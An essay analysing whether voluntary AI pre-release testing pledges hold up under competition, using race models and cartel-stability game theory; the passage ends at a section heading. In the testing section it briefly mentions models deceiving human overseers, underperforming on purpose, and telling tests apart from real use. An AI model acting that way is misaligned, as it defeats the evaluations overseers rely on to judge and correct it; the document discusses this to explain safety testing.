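# Voluntary AI safety pledges under competitive pressure

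## What a testing pledge asks, and how outsiders could gain

A voluntary AI safety pledge is a public promise about safety that no law requires and no regulator enforces as such. Since 2023, most of the leading frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability, have made several. Many of these pledges concern pre-release testing, in which a developer checks a model for dangerous capabilities and behaviour before offering it to customers. Testing takes time, and a rival that made no pledge can spend that time selling. Many people argue that this advantage will eventually push the companies that made pledges to weaken or abandon them.

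The line between voluntary pledges and legal duties is not always clear. The US Federal Trade Commission can pursue a company that deceives consumers, and quietly ignoring a public promise might count as deception. Legislators have also turned some promises into duties. In May OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices line up with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and with the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act. Its older Preparedness Framework still covers practices that go beyond the law. The argument about competition applies mainly to those practices, because legal duties also bind rivals in the same market.

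### What testing involves

Testers try to find the worst a model can do. They set it tasks in areas such as hacking or laboratory work and see how far it gets. In red-teaming, they try to trick or pressure it into misbehaving. A company's own staff can do much of this, but developers also bring in independent specialists. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes in unusually concrete terms how this works. For GPT-5, external teams examined long stretches of autonomous work, deception of human overseers, the planning of laboratory experiments and offensive hacking. They tested early versions of the model, and some teams received versions without the usual safeguards, because testers learn little about what a model can do when it refuses a dangerous request. Several teams could also read the model's written reasoning, which helps them catch a model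 that underperforms on purpose.

External testing takes time. Testers sign confidentiality agreements, and the developer has to set up secure access for them. When OpenAI prepared gpt-oss, an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify), it asked external assessors only to review its worst-case experiments, not to repeat them. Even that took several weeks, and the assessors' comments led the company to change the experiments.

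The work that follows a bad result is the hardest to predict. The developer has to retrain the model or build new safeguards around it, then test again, because a repair can fail or break something else. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) records that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards after tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop dangerous weapons. It also notes that reliable testing has become harder because models more often distinguish tests from real use. A developer that takes this problem seriously probably needs longer tests. OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before it goes to the public. The company acknowledges in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its requirements slow its releases.

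Still, testing time differs from testing delay, which is how much later a release happens because tests, or the repairs they prompt, must finish first. Suppose tests and repairs take eight weeks, while preparing server capacity and sales material for the launch takes six. The delay is then two weeks. If tests and repairs take five weeks, there is no delay. Companies also have considerable control over how long tests take. According to a Financial Times report summarised in The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, OpenAI tested GPT-4 for six months but gave testers of its later o3 model only days.

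Governments test models too, but companies still decide whether to release them. At a summit in Britain in November 2023, leading developers accepted government tests before and after release. The British government said its new testing institute would take no responsibility for release decisions, according to Pinsent Masons' *AI safety risk testing regime agreed at safety summit*. By May 2026 all five major US developers were giving a Commerce Department centre early access to their models, again voluntarily, and the centre had completed more than 40 assessments, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

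### Waiting to release is not stopping training

A company that promises to delay a release can still train its next model and use the finished one in-house, while a company that promises to stop training gives up both the next model and the research that leads to it. Public debate in 2026 has often used "pacing" to mean both. Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, separates them in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wanting companies to take adequate time to make their models safe, with outside evaluators to confirm it, but not wanting training to halt. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, said in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that a developer needs enough time to meet a reasonable safety bar, rather than a fixed number of days.

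The focus has started to shift from deployment to training, though. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the companies' earlier safety policies dealt mainly with the deployment of finished models, The Free Press Journal reported in *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*. That month OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to document the safety of a frontier training run before they continue it. The proposal concerned reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and reward. Under such a requirement, some of the waiting would happen during training.

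Holding back a finished model postpones its sales, whereas a training pause may set back every later model as well. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for a time in September 2026, "at a real competitive cost", according to its statement *People must remain in control of the future*. This is the company's own judgement, and it gave no figure. Because it concerns a training pause, it is also weak evidence of how much a company would lose by testing a finished model for three more weeks.

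### What the main pledges require

Seven companies made the first joint pledge at the White House in July 2023. Tech Brew's *The problem with Big Tech's voluntary AI safety commitments* lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They promised internal and external security testing of their systems "before their release", according to the fact sheet in *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, held by AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents. A fuller text from that September, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), lists what the testers should look at, including whether a model can help with biological and chemical weapons or hacking, control physical equipment, or copy itself. It does not cover what happens when the tests go badly, so a company could run every test, publish the results and release the model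 anyway without breaching the letter of the pledge.

The July text, reproduced in Digital Watch's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies*, was also narrow in scope. It covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so a signatory that trailed the leaders could release its best model without the pledge applying to it. The September text fixed this by using each company's own most advanced model as the benchmark.

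The commitments that 16 companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024 go further. According to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company assesses its models before deployment and sets thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable. It promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguard can keep the risk below those thresholds. But each company sets its own thresholds, with outside advice, and may change its approach if it gives its reasons in public. More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's page for the commitments (2024).

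The companies' own safety policies work in a similar way. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (both 2023) make a model's release depend on safeguards that match its measured dangers. Both companies have since revised them. The two US arrangements of 2026 are less strict about release. The White House's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), invites developers to show certain models to the government early and rules out a licensing requirement. The accord that six companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026 concerns controls and audits. None of the passages quoted in The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* obliges a company to delay a launch.

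| Date | Pledge | Who makes it | Does anyone have to wait? |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | White House commitments | Seven US companies | Only until the tests are done; no duty to hold back a model that does badly |
| From 2023 | Companies' own safety policies | Anthropic and OpenAI, later others | Yes, on conditions that each company sets and can revise |
| May 2024 | Seoul commitments | 16 companies at first | Yes, in the extreme case, by each company's own thresholds |
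| June 2026 | Executive Order 14409 | Developers that opt in | Not as such; the government may have up to 30 days' access before other trusted partners |
| September 2026 | White House accord | Six companies | No |

Only the company policies and the Seoul text require anyone to hold back a model because of its test results, and in both cases the company that wants to release the model also judges the results.

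### The argument in five claims

A signatory is a developer that has accepted a given pledge. An outsider has not accepted it and may release without waiting. A developer's status is specific to each pledge and can change. For example, xAI was not among the seven companies that made pledges in July 2023, but it signed in Seoul ten months later. A defector is a signatory that secretly breaks its promise. Inspectors can catch defectors, which is the purpose of Amodei's proposal to place independent evaluators inside each company with access like that of employees. Inspection achieves nothing against an outsider, because there is no promise to check. Either the outsider has to join, or governments have to impose a common rule, a limit that binds every relevant developer.

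Many people in the industry share the worry about outsiders. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes each company as under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down unilaterally. Business Standard's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress* explained that a company that slows down may simply let its competitors move ahead. The signatories know this pressure first-hand, but their statement is about the speed of AI research, and it reports their experience without measuring the pressure.

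Applied to pre-release testing, the argument consists of five claims:

1. Testing delays release.
2. The delay costs the signatory customers, revenue, staff or part of its research lead.
3. Outsiders capture some of what the signatory loses.
4. The loss is greater than what the signatory gains by signing.
5. The signatory therefore leaves the pledge or weakens it.

The argument fails if any of its five claims is false. If each claim had an 80% chance of being true and they were independent, all five would hold only about a third of the time. In reality the claims are linked (a long delay makes a large loss more likely), so the figure is only a reason not to treat the argument as obvious. A signatory might still abandon its pledge for some unrelated reason.

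Even a real delay may lose a signatory little business. TechTarget's *What Trump's AI executive order means for CIOs* advised corporate technology chiefs to allow for government review in their plans, and a signatory loses much less when a buyer reschedules a purchase than when it changes supplier. Buyers that do change supplier may go to another signatory whose model is ready. Recruiting outsiders to the pledge would not prevent that loss, because they did not cause it.

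Weighing the losses from signing against the gains is the hardest comparison to settle because the gains vary so much. A pledge may reassure customers. It may also help a company win government contracts. TechTarget suggested that the "voluntary" review of June 2026 might be an unofficial requirement for suppliers to federal agencies. Brandie Nonnecke of the University of California, Berkeley, suggested to Tech Brew in 2023 that the companies wanted to help write the standards by which others would judge them. Testing can also prevent an accident. One participant in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study that gathered the judgements of 272 experts, expected developers to want to avoid an AI version of the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident because they would fear the backlash. Another comment in the study was that market forces will push firms to release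 models even when they understand internally that great harm is probable. These are individual remarks, not survey results, and they do not contradict each other. Which force is stronger probably depends on the company and the model.

Outsiders also get some of the benefit of a signatory's testing without contributing to it, which economists call free riding. If a signatory's caution prevents a disaster that would have turned the public against AI, outsiders benefit as much as the signatory does. A pledge can therefore benefit the industry as a whole and still leave the company that keeps it worse off.

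A company that finds its pledge a bad bargain will not necessarily abandon it, because breaking a public promise has consequences that a company which never signed does not face. A signatory under pressure could test faster, or rewrite its pledge as a competitor-contingent commitment, a promise whose force depends on what rival developers do. It could also lobby for a common rule. In its statement on its September pause, OpenAI called for shared standards so that more cautious developers would not be at a disadvantage.

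### The prisoner's dilemma

The prisoner's dilemma is game theory's standard model of this kind of trap. Two firms each have a new AI model and must decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to wait for tests or release it at once. The numbers are invented units of profit.

| | Firm B waits | Firm B releases |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A waits** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **Firm A releases** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

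If B waits, A earns 4 by releasing and 3 by waiting. If B releases, A earns 2 by releasing and 1 by waiting. A therefore does better to release whatever B does, and the same holds for B. So both release and earn 2 each, although each would have earned 3 if both had waited. An agreement is stable if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. An agreement to wait would not be stable here, because either firm would gain one unit by leaving. If A has signed a pledge to wait and B is an outsider that will release in any event, only the right-hand column matters, and A loses one unit by keeping its pledge.

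These conclusions depend on the payoffs chosen. Suppose a firm that releases an untested model expects to lose 2 units through accidents, lawsuits and lost trust. Releasing alone then earns 2 instead of 4, and releasing together earns nothing. Waiting is now the better choice whatever the rival does, since it earns 3 rather than 2 if the rival waits and 1 rather than 0 if the rival releases. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) rightly limits its claim, stating that competition becomes a collective-action problem under some conditions and does not invariably reduce safety.

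The table also leaves out most of what is particular to the AI case. It has two equally strong firms that choose only once, either to wait or to release, and can't test for a shorter time instead. Real developers release models repeatedly and can respond to a rival's move with their next release. The table also omits governments and customers. Most importantly, it ignores how long a lead lasts. A firm that releases first earns the same 4 units whether it leads for a week or a year, but the damage an outsider can do to a signatory depends heavily on the length of that lead.

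## Models of a race: what waiting costs and what outsiders gain

Economists and game theorists have built several models in which the value of a lead can vary. Most describe developers who trade safety against speed, not companies that hold back a finished AI model for testing, so applying their results to testing pledges requires some care. They are still the best available guide to how large an outsider's advantage could be and what it depends on.

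### Trading safety for speed

Much of this work goes back to a model in *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random skill level between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between teams. A rival's success is therefore as good as the team's own when e = 0 and as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

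Suppose no team knows its own skill or any other team's. A team that cuts its safety level s by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning is worth s × e more than losing to an equally careful rival, where e is the enmity between teams. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the one case out of n in which the team would have won anyway. The gain equals the expected loss when s = µ/(en), so the probability of disaster is 1 − µ/(en), or zero if that number is negative. With µ = 1 and full enmity (e = 1), the risk is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. If enmity falls to 0.5, two teams take every precaution, but five still run a 60% risk.

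A large µ means that skill mostly decides the race, so a team gains little by skimping on safety. When all teams know each other's skill, the winner's safety equals its lead over the second team divided by e, up to the maximum of 1, so a developer can be more careful when its lead is larger. On the whole, knowing about skill makes the race more dangerous. In the two-team example, the risk rises from a half to two thirds once the teams know their own skill, whether or not they also know each other's.

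In this game, each unit of safety reduces the score by one unit. Because this tradeoff is an assumption, the model is not evidence that testing delays releases or that delays lose customers. It is useful for working out what follows if both are true.

### When unsafe developers take over

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) extends the race to many rounds and adds sales in each one. In each round, a developer either follows safety rules, which costs c, or skips them and works s times as fast. Developers split a revenue of b per round in proportion to their speed, and the first to complete W rounds takes a large prize B. A developer that never follows the rules has a probability p of a disaster that wipes out its earnings. Others may also discover in any round that a developer has skipped the rules, and it then sells nothing that round.

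Han and colleagues simulated a population of 100 developers who imitate those who earn more, rather than calculating their best move, and looked at which behaviour spread. When the prize is much larger than the revenue from sales, the outcome depends on two thresholds for p, the probability that an unsafe developer suffers a disaster. Two unsafe developers finish s times as fast as two safe ones, so they earn s times as much per round if no disaster strikes. Developers therefore earn more when all are safe than when all are unsafe if p > 1 − 1/s. But an unsafe developer that meets a safe one takes the whole prize instead of half. Taking a safe and an unsafe opponent together, an unsafe developer earns 3s(1 − p) for every 1 that a safe developer earns, so safe behaviour spreads only when p > 1 − 1/(3s).

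If skipping safety makes a developer 50% faster (s = 1.5), the two thresholds are 33% and 78%. Below 33%, developers earn most when all of them rush, although this leaves out harm to anyone else. Between the thresholds, they face a prisoner's dilemma, and unsafe behaviour takes over. Above 78%, fear of disaster is enough to make them behave safely. With five developers instead of two, the upper threshold rises to 94%, because a larger group is more likely to contain at least one unsafe developer, and one is enough to win the race.

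Some developers in the simulation started out safe and then copied whatever their rival had done in the previous round. This did not help them in a short race, since the unsafe rival had already gained its lead in the first round. Threats of retaliation work better in models of repeated play, which the next section covers. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives a hint of how people behave in such a game. Its human players were more inclined to choose the unsafe option when they lagged behind.

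When the prize is so distant that current sales matter more, an outsider can lose its advantage if customers learn that it skipped the tests and stop buying. In the example values that Han and colleagues use, safety costs 1, the developers share revenue of 4, and skipping safety brings the same 50% gain in speed. If nobody ever discovers unsafe work, a safe developer earns 1.6 in total from one round against a safe opponent and one against an unsafe opponent, while an unsafe developer earns 4.4. Consistently safe developers then prevail only if the disaster risk exceeds 64%. If the chance of discovery is one half in each round, the safe developer earns 2.8 and the unsafe one 2.7, so safe developers prevail even with no risk of disaster.

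Two follow-ups suggest that the basic game may overstate the danger. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) models developers who compete only with their neighbours in a network. A regular grid made almost no difference, but unsafe behaviour fell markedly when a few developers had many competitors and most had few. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) found several scenarios in which rewards for safe developers sped up development and kept it safe. Both results depend on the assumption that developers imitate more successful ones, which is doubtful for half a dozen large companies that watch each other closely and plan years ahead.

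### A prize for arriving early

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the economist Li Gan models N labs that plan ahead during a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab devotes a constant share of its computing power to capability research, 5% to safety, and the rest to serving customers. More capability research ends the period sooner but also raises the danger, because safety knowledge has had less time to accumulate when the powerful models appear.

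A lab chooses its research share to maximise this payoff:

U = e^(−H) × e^(−rT) × (Πp + B)

H is the cumulative hazard, averaged over the labs, and e^(−H) is the probability that no catastrophe occurs. A catastrophe at any lab destroys every lab's stake. T is the lab's own arrival date in months, and r is the monthly rate at which it discounts later income. B is the value of its business if all goes well. Π is an extra prize for commercial leadership, which the lab wins with probability p.

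The labs' arrival dates determine p through a logit contest, a standard formula for competitions in which being ahead helps without guaranteeing victory:

p = e^(−κT) / (sum of e^(−κT) over all labs)

Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against any one rival by e^κ. If κ is zero, the winner is random, regardless of when each lab arrives. If κ is very large, the first lab to arrive almost certainly wins. Gan's main value for κ is 0.075 per month. At that value, a lab that arrives a year before two rivals who arrive together has a 55% chance of winning, compared with 33% if all three arrive at the same time. Only the differences between arrival dates matter, so the odds do not change if every lab arrives a month later.

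To find out how much delay a lab will accept, Gan defines the value of a month as the amount by which one more month of delay lowers the cumulative hazard. With three labs (N = 3), r = 0.25% and a prize three times as large as B, a lab that speeds up by a month gains 0.25% through discounting. Its chance of the prize also rises by about 1.7 percentage points, which adds 2.5% to the value of its stake, for a total gain of 2.75%. Its own research accounts for a third of the industry's hazard, so it counts only a third of the value of a month. The lab therefore accepts a month's delay only if the value of a month is at least three times 2.75%, or about 8.3%.

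For any number of labs, this hurdle is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where π is the prize's share of everything at stake, Π/(Π + NB), here 0.5. The first term comes to 3 × 0.25% = 0.75%, and the second to 0.075 × 2 × 0.5 = 7.5%.

A rule that sets the same research share for every lab has a hurdle of only r, or 0.25%, because all labs then arrive together, so no lab loses the prize by delaying, and the rule takes the whole hazard into account. The racing hurdle is 33 times as high. Each lab on its own would reject a month of delay that lowers the cumulative hazard by 0.08, but the three together would accept one that lowers it by 0.003.

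In Gan's model, three racing labs put 50% of their computing power into research, get through the takeoff period in 18 months and run a 75% risk of catastrophe. The best common rule for the labs cuts research to 0.06%, lengthens the period to 69 months and lowers the risk to 6%. Such a near-standstill is hardly practical, but Gan also calculates the best rule that delays arrival by no more than 12 months. It allows 7.7% of computing power for research and leaves a 47% risk.

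More competitors raise the risk. With two labs, research falls to 11% and the risk to 53%. With four or five, research hits its ceiling of 95% and the risk reaches 81%. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race to artificial general intelligence in which firms split scarce resources between speed and safety. Above a critical market size, firms in this model race even though they expect reaching the goal to leave them worse off. Fragmentation raises the risk here too, because it shifts a fixed pool of industry resources towards speed.

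Gan's more surprising result on open source is that if every lab published its capability findings immediately, no lab could get ahead, and all of them would slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, releases are delayed, labs keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read what the labs publish, so it does not follow that an outsider with an open-weight model slows the race.

### What one lab's restraint achieves

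Gan then lets one of the three labs slow down while the others remain free to respond.

| Research share of the restrained lab | Rivals' research share | Risk if one lab slows | Risk if all three slow | Part of the common rule's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

If only one lab adopts the common rule's 0.06% share, its rivals cut their research share from 50% to 35% and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. This reduction is 27% of what the rule achieves when it binds every lab. Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge on speed achieves little unless it binds every lab, and that even a pledge by all three would not hold, since each would gain by speeding up again. In this model, the White House accord of September 2026 does not slow the race, because it lets each lab choose its own speed.

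The table also supports a less gloomy reading. Restraint by one lab in three delivers more than a quarter of the benefit, and its rivals slow down too. They do so because, with one competitor almost out of the contest, each already has about an even chance of the prize, and an extra month's lead adds less to the value of its stake. This response depends on the size of the prize. For small changes, rivals slow down if Π/B is larger than N(N − 2) and speed up if it is smaller. The two are equal in Gan's example, so a somewhat smaller prize could make outsiders respond to mild restraint by racing harder.

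Under Gan's formulas, a restrained lab at 10% research arrives about ten months after its rivals, and its chance of winning the prize drops from 33% to about 19%. At 0.06%, it arrives four years late and has about a 1% chance. But its overall payoff falls by only about a fifth at 0.06% and by a few per cent at 5%, because restraint is also valuable when a lab that races has a 75% chance of losing everything. Whether a signatory loses more than it gains therefore depends as much on how dangerous it believes the race is as on what outsiders do.

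### Three months of testing

Gan models the speed of research over a whole takeoff period, not the release date of one product. The contest formula can still give a rough estimate of how much a testing delay reduces a company's chance of market leadership, if we assume that a month's delay to a release reduces that chance as much as a month's delay reduces the chance of winning Gan's race.

Suppose three firms have equally good models ready on the same day. Two have signed a testing pledge and wait three months, while the outsider releases at once. This head start multiplies the outsider's odds against each signatory by e^(0.075 × 3), or 1.25. Its chance of winning the prize is then 1.25/(1.25 + 1 + 1), or about 38.5%, and each signatory's is about 31%. If all three wait, each has a 33% chance.

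| Delay of the two signatories | Outsider's chance of the prize | Each signatory's chance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Two weeks | 34.1% | 32.9% |
| Three months | 38.5% | 30.7% |
| Six months | 44.0% | 28.0% |
| One year | 55.2% | 22.4% |

With these numbers, a year's delay would matter a great deal, but a two-week delay hardly matters, like the one in the earlier example of tests that overlap with launch preparations.

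Each signatory loses less when more firms sign. If only one firm waits three months, its chance falls to 28.5%, a loss almost twice as large as each firm's when two wait. But a single outsider gains 5 points when both rivals wait, compared with only about 2 points each for two outsiders when one rival waits. The incentive to stay out therefore grows as more firms sign, which is a central difficulty for any agreement.

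The tests may prevent enough harm to offset these losses. With Gan's payoff, a three-month wait lowers each of the two signatories' expected value by a little under 5%, mostly by reducing its chance of winning the prize. The pledge leaves them no worse off if their tests lower the cumulative hazard by about 0.05, or roughly five percentage points of catastrophe risk when that risk is small to begin with. That is a large reduction to expect from one round of testing. But the calculation leaves out the smaller accidents, lawsuits and embarrassments that tests can also prevent, and for most releases these probably matter more to the company than catastrophe does.

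The calculation also makes the strong assumption that a three-month wait puts a firm three months behind in Gan's race. Training can continue during the tests, so the firm may fall less far behind than the table implies. But the table leaves out the sales the firm misses during the wait, which may be the larger cost for a company that has to pay for its data centres.

### How much depends on the scenario

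No one has measured κ in the AI market. Gan chose 0.075 because at that value three racing labs put exactly 50% of their computing power into research, which is the model's starting assumption. The 18 months and the 75% risk come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed AI scenarios. Gan calls the calibration illustrative. The results show what kind of contest would explain a race at that speed, but they cannot confirm that one exists.

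These figures also shift considerably with the assumed danger. Gan repeats the exercise with a 25% risk of catastrophe at full speed. The racing hurdle falls from 8.3% to 1.7%, or from 33 times the hurdle under a common rule to about 7 times. Fitting the contest to this case gives a κ of only about 0.01. In the testing example, a three-month wait by its rivals then raises the outsider's chance from 33% to just 34%. The same delay and formula can therefore give the outsider a noticeable advantage or almost none, depending entirely on the assumed risk of catastrophe, which has no obvious connection with how customers choose between products.

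Below a risk of about 12%, no value of κ fits. The labs have so little reason to slow down that they would put more than half of their computing power into research even if the prize did not depend on speed. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the risk at 5 to 10%, though those estimates do not assume a full-speed takeoff, so they should be lower than the model's. Still, a company that shares the researchers' view might race without pressure from outsiders, and recruiting the outsiders to a pledge would not stop it.

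Even in the main scenario, competition for the prize explains only part of the gap between the race and the common rule. When Gan removes that competition from the model by making the prize a lottery, research drops to 0.33% and the risk to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap. But if each lab first has to count the full hazard of its own research, research falls to 3.1% and the risk to 33%, and removing the competition afterwards closes only 39% of the original gap. Averaged over the two orders, competition accounts for 65% of the gap, and for 44% in the 25% case. The rest comes from each lab's neglect of the danger it creates for the others. Liability for harm could reduce that part without any agreement among competitors.

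In the model, labs serve customers, but the revenue does not count towards a lab's payoff, so a lab loses nothing by moving computing power from customers to research. Real companies need that revenue to pay for their next AI model, which could make them less eager to race on research and more eager to release what they have.

Safety effort is also fixed, which is a problem for an argument about testing, because testing is a form of safety effort. When Gan raises every lab's safety share from 5% to 25%, racing labs increase their research from 50% to 75%, and the risk falls only to 54%. Under a common rule with the same safety share, it would be 4%. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) lets competing developers choose their own safety effort, and its results are less uniform. In some of its scenarios, cheaper computing power leads to more safety. Subsidizing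 a developer that is much more safety-conscious than its rivals often helps, but subsidizing one that is only somewhat more safety-conscious can do harm.

Gan's labs also commit to one speed for the whole race and cannot react to each other. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change speed at any moment. They earn profits throughout, and both lose all future profits in a disaster. If the danger is low, the firms race. If it is high, they hold back until safety research catches up, even without an agreement or regulator. At intermediate levels of danger, the same firms with the same technology may do either, depending on what each expects of the other. Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress until release, because a firm that cheats builds a larger lead before its rival can respond. Armstrong and colleagues had found that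 information makes a race more dangerous, but their teams choose only once and cannot respond to what they learn.

### When competition favours safety

In all of these races except Han and colleagues' long one, the market rewards speed. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, examines a market that rewards safety. One provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that want a chatbot. When the chatbot makes a mistake, such as giving customers bad legal advice about a cancellation, the agency faces fines or a damaged reputation. Both the provider and the agencies can spend money on safety training to make such mistakes rarer.

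An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from the others, so each agency invests more in safety than would maximize the industry's total profit. The size of the effect depends on the number of agencies, m, and the similarity of their products, which Tsoy expresses as a number γ between 0 and 1. An agency's own profit is (2 + γ(m − 2))/(2 − γ) times as sensitive to its accident costs as the industry's profit is. With three agencies and γ = 0.5, this factor is 1.67. If accidents are inversely proportional to the amount of safety data, each agency that invests has about 29% more safety data behind its chatbot than a cartel of agencies would choose. The prospect of taking business from rivals also drives the labs in Gan's model to race, but in Tsoy's model it makes firms more careful because the safer product wins the sale.

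Tsoy's result is less reassuring for frontier developers than it may sound. Each travel agency spends less on safety as the number of agencies grows, because competition also reduces the profits that make safety worth paying for. A frontier developer is like the provider, not the agencies, and the provider may invest too little in safety because its fees capture only part of the agencies' benefit from a safer model. In an appendix, Tsoy sketches a market with several providers and finds that competition between them lowers their fees but does not change safety investment. If the agencies can fall back on a free open-weight model, total investment in safety is generally lower.

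Safety in this model costs money but takes no time, so being careful never delays a firm. Tsoy also excludes catastrophic risks and assumes that no firm can use the technology to drive the others out of the market. Gan and Armstrong and colleagues had in mind the situations that Tsoy excludes, so the models conflict less than their conclusions suggest.

Which model fits depends largely on who is harmed when something goes wrong. A business that buys an AI model will notice if it invents facts, leaks data or deceives the staff who supervise it, and may well pay more, or wait, for one that testers have checked for such faults. Tsoy's model is a reasonable guide to these tests, and a signatory can hope to recover some of what it loses by delaying. The same buyer has little commercial reason to care whether the model could help a stranger build a biological weapon. That failure would mostly harm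 other people, so the race models are a better fit for tests of this kind. A typical round of pre-release testing covers both kinds of failure, so customers may reward a company for only some of the time it spends on testing.

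## Models of an agreement: when signatories stay and when they leave

A company may never recover from customers what it spends checking whether its model could help someone build a weapon, so a signatory needs some other reason to keep its pledge. One possible reason is that the other signatories might stop delaying too if it left. The race models mostly leave out this reaction. The labs in Gan's model, for instance, refuse delays that a common rule would include, partly because each lab takes its rivals' speed as given. Economists who study cartels and treaties have worked out when the prospect of such a reaction is enough to keep members from leaving.

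### Two conditions for a stable group

d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues (1983), in *On the stability of collusive price leadership*, studied an industry in which some firms form a cartel and the rest stay outside. The cartel sells less in order to raise the price. Outsiders enjoy the higher price without limiting their own sales, so they always earn more than members. As the economist George Stigler had remarked of mergers in 1950, other firms will give the promoter almost any encouragement short of joining. It seems to follow that every cartel must fall apart.

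To see why it doesn't follow, let S(k) be a member's profit when the cartel has k members, and O(k) an outsider's. The definition of a stable agreement then becomes two inequalities:

S(k) ≥ O(k − 1), so no member gains by leaving (internal stability)

O(k) ≥ S(k + 1), so no outsider gains by joining (external stability)

Outsiders earn O(k), which is more than members earn, but a member that left would earn only O(k − 1) because the cartel would shrink and the price would fall. Suppose there are six firms, with the demand and cost curves that d'Aspremont and colleagues use as an example, and each earns 100 when there is no cartel. In a cartel of three, a member earns 106.7 and an outsider earns 113.8. A member that left would earn 105.8, and an outsider that joined would earn 112.5, so no firm gains by leaving or joining.

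d'Aspremont and colleagues prove that a stable cartel exists in any industry with a finite number of identical firms. A cartel of one firm does no worse than no cartel at all. If an outsider wants to join, let it in. The larger cartel is internally stable, because whatever made the newcomer want to join also makes each member want to stay. Repeat this until nobody else wants to join or every firm is a member. The proof fails when firms are so numerous that one departure has no effect on the price, and then no cartel is stable. Frontier AI has few developers, so a departure would be hard to miss.

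### Six firms and a testing pledge

*Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) applied this approach to treaties, which no outside authority can enforce. A simpler version in *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) is easy to adapt to a testing pledge.

Suppose six firms each decide whether to wait for tests. Waiting costs a firm 2.5 and gives every firm, itself included, a benefit of 1, perhaps because it makes an accident that damages the whole industry less likely. If k firms wait, the payoffs are:

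Signatory: k − 2.5

Outsider: k

A firm that waits on its own initiative ends up 1.5 worse off than if it had released, whatever the others do. But if all six wait, each gets 3.5, compared with nothing if all release at once, so this is again a prisoner's dilemma, with six players.

Barrett assumes that signatories decide together and choose what is best for the group. Two signatories would get −0.5 each by waiting, so they would release. Three would get 0.5 each, so three is the smallest group worth joining. If one of the three leaves, the other two no longer gain by waiting and release too. The firm that left then gets 0 instead of 0.5, so it is better off staying. An outsider gets 3 and would get only 1.5 as the fourth signatory, so it stays out.

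A group of four is not stable. Each member gets 1.5, but if one leaves, the other three keep waiting because they still gain from it, and the firm that left gets 3. Larger groups are unstable for the same reason. In a group of six, each member gets 3.5 but would get 5 by leaving.

So a pledge can survive even though outsiders earn six times as much as signatories, because it would collapse if any signatory left. McEvoy and Stranlund (2006), in *Enforcing 'Self-Enforcing' International Environmental Agreements*, show that in this kind of model a group is stable only if a single exit makes it collapse. But the six firms gain only 10.5 in total, half of the 21 they would gain if all of them waited.

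The example assumes that the firms are identical, that each either waits or doesn't, and that every additional firm that waits adds the same benefit. It also assumes that signatories notice a departure immediately and can respond together. Real signatories might shorten their tests when one of them leaves, rather than abandon testing. An example from the FAO, the United Nations agency for food and agriculture, allows for a partial response like this. Ten countries choose how much pollution to prevent, and if one of three signatories leaves, the other two cut their efforts from 120 units each to 80. Three is still the stable number. The agreement raises the countries' total net benefit from 38,000 to 57,200, while full cooperation would raise it to 200,000.

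### When outsiders take business

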